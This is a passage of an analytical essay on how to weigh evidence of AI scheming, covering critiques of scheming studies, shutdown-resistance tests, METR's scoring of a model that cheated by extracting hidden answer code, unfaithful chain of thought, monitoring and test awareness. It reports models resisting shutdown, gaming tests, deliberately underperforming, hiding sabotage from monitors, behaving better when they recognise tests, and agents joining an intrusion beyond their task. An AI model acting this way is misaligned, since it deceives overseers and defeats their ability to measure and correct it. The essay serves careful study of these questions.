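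Summerfield and colleagues criticize the scheming studies for relying on anecdotes, often lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results in language that assumes the models have beliefs and desires. One of their examples is a study of models that cheated at chess, which reported that o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. They accept that this is cheating, but the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when it might equally have played badly.

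One suggested test of the shutdown result uses a harmless story. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better, and it wavers between them. This conflict has the same structure as one between orders to finish a task and to shut down, but nobody would call it a threat to humanity. DeepMind's experiments used a similar control. They kept the shutdown but removed the conflict, and the resistance disappeared.

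Researchers who study deceptive behaviour argue that a single case proves a model can do something dangerous, which matters when the worst outcome is very bad. Summerfield and colleagues reply that when a tennis player wrongly calls a serve out, only repeated wrong calls can show whether the player is cheating or made a mistake. Both points are sound, because a single case can show that a model has a capability but not how often the model will use it.

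Some also argue that the stakes justify acting on weak evidence. The stakes do justify precautions, such as the patrol at the radio station, but they don't make scheming more probable. One reply to the paper's charge of exaggeration is that it is unfair to blame researchers for headlines they could not foresee. This is reasonable for some press coverage, but Summerfield and colleagues also quote papers that themselves say models "understand that they are scheming".

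The most serious objection is that following instructions and scheming can overlap. An agent that deceives people to finish the task they gave it may do as much harm as one with a goal of its own. Summerfield and colleagues find instruction-following much less worrying, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. But the agents in the July 2026 intrusion recognised that the attack lay outside their task and went ahead, which weakens that reassurance. The intrusion also happened in real systems, so critics can't dismiss it as contrived. The paper's criticism of method still stands, though, and researchers needed the counts and comparisons it recommends to work out what those agents were trying to do.

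### One model, three measurements

The choice of label can also change a measurement of a model's abilities. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

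| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As if the attempt had not happened | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

For example, a model might make ten attempts at a long task, solving it honestly twice, failing three times and cheating five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the cheating attempts are excluded and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure puts the task within the model's 50% horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* adds that discarding the cheating attempts meant losing data from some of the most informative tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval around 71 hours.

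The right way to score cheating attempts depends on why the model cheated. METR's usual rule, which counts them as failures, is correct if the model could not have solved the tasks, but it understates the model's ability if cheating was just easier. Leaving the attempts out is fair only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it can and cannot solve. METR could learn more by closing the loopholes and running the tasks again. It also notes that a task's wording can affect how often models cheat, and it does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

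METR found the openness of the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. A later model that misbehaved much less could worry METR more, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. That is a sensible caution, but taken too far it would make every result alarming. To avoid this, researchers need evidence that a model can't easily control. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

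### Logs, reasoning and what lies inside the model

Action logs are usually the best evidence of what a model did, but they are weaker evidence of why. For example, a log entry for renaming a shutdown script looks the same whether the model misread its instructions or was trying to avoid shutdown. An agent with enough access can also falsify the logs, as Stuxnet falsified the readings at Natanz, so developers need to store them where the agent can't change them.

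Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model produces before it acts. It can reveal a motive directly, but it may also omit one. Summerfield and colleagues describe research in which models often changed their answer after seeing a hint but mentioned the hint in their reasoning in only 20% to 30% of cases. If models mention a hint in a quarter of the cases where they use it, finding no mention lowers the odds that a model used the hint by only about a quarter.

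A stated motive may also be wrong. Palisade could not see the reasoning of OpenAI's models, so it asked them afterwards to explain their behavior. One answered that it had followed an instruction to override the shutdown, when its instruction had been the opposite. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, similarly warns against treating the attacking agents' reasoning as evidence of plotting (Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*).

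Written reasoning may be less useful in newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, says that Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform undetected, and it sometimes hid acts of sabotage from OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. It notes that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. It still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

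In an OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This is good evidence of better behaviour only if the monitors are about as likely to catch misbehaviour by one model as by the other. If they caught a hypothetical 80% of the earlier model's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, the flags would halve with no change in behaviour. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra behaves better.

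Astra also uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

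A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it works, would be harder for it to disguise than its words, but it is difficult to know whether researchers interpret them correctly. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* describes one check, in which researchers train a model to have a known fault and see whether others can find it from the activations, much as a radar is tested with a known target. But training a model on one narrow fault can leave unusually obvious traces, so a method that finds planted faults may miss ones that arose naturally.

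Training records can show whether a developer rewarded the behaviour, which makes them the best evidence of a badly specified reward. They helped in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI found that training had rewarded a similar break-in. They are less reliable for detecting tampering. Researchers have given a model a liking for cats by training it on sequences of numbers, and nobody reading those numbers would have guessed the effect. Outsiders also rarely see training records.

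Every source has gaps, so investigators do best to combine them. *Why Did My Model Do That?* reports that careful changes to the prompt were by far the most effective way to check an explanation, and recommends using several independent methods. In one case, DeepSeek R1 seemed to deceive people because it was staying consistent with earlier behaviour that the experimenters had constructed for it. Even good methods depend on a well-designed test. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that conflicting orders and accidental hints can produce interesting behaviour that reveals nothing about a model's motives.

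### How far the comparison with sensors holds

Base rates matter as much for AI models as for radars. A striking transcript is weak evidence until researchers know how many ordinary ones they searched to find it. If one run in 10,000 produces a threatening sentence by chance, a developer who reads a million runs should expect about 100 such runs.

Independent evidence also matters, and repeated runs of one prompt don't provide it. A thousand runs can measure precisely how often a model resists shutdown, but if the prompt is ambiguous, every run shares that ambiguity, just as two fence alarms can share a power supply. Rewording the prompt gives better evidence about the cause. Agreement between two models from one company is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they may have learned the same habit from similar training.

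Investigators can rerun an AI system, which they could not do with the 1979 flash. DeepMind ran each version of its shutdown test 1,000 times. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.3%. That is a strong result for an experiment but less reassuring for a product, since an agent run a million times could still fail 3,000 times. The limit also applies only to the prompt and setting tested.

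The larger problem is that a model may recognise a test. Gemini often suspected it was being tested, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about how it was being evaluated. Schlatter and colleagues also cite work by Anthropic in which models showed more self-preservation when they wrote that they thought the situation was real. Summerfield and colleagues question whether a model that can spot tests in other people's transcripts also knows when it is being tested itself, but a model doesn't need self-awareness to behave differently when a prompt looks artificial.

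Unlike a faulty chip, an AI model could behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations but never in tests it recognises, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Testers would then see a rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the true one, and running more tests would only make them more confident in the wrong figure.

Monitoring real use avoids this problem. OpenAI says it now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. If the monitors flag a failure, the developer can replay the situation with one sentence changed, as long as the replay still looks real to the model.
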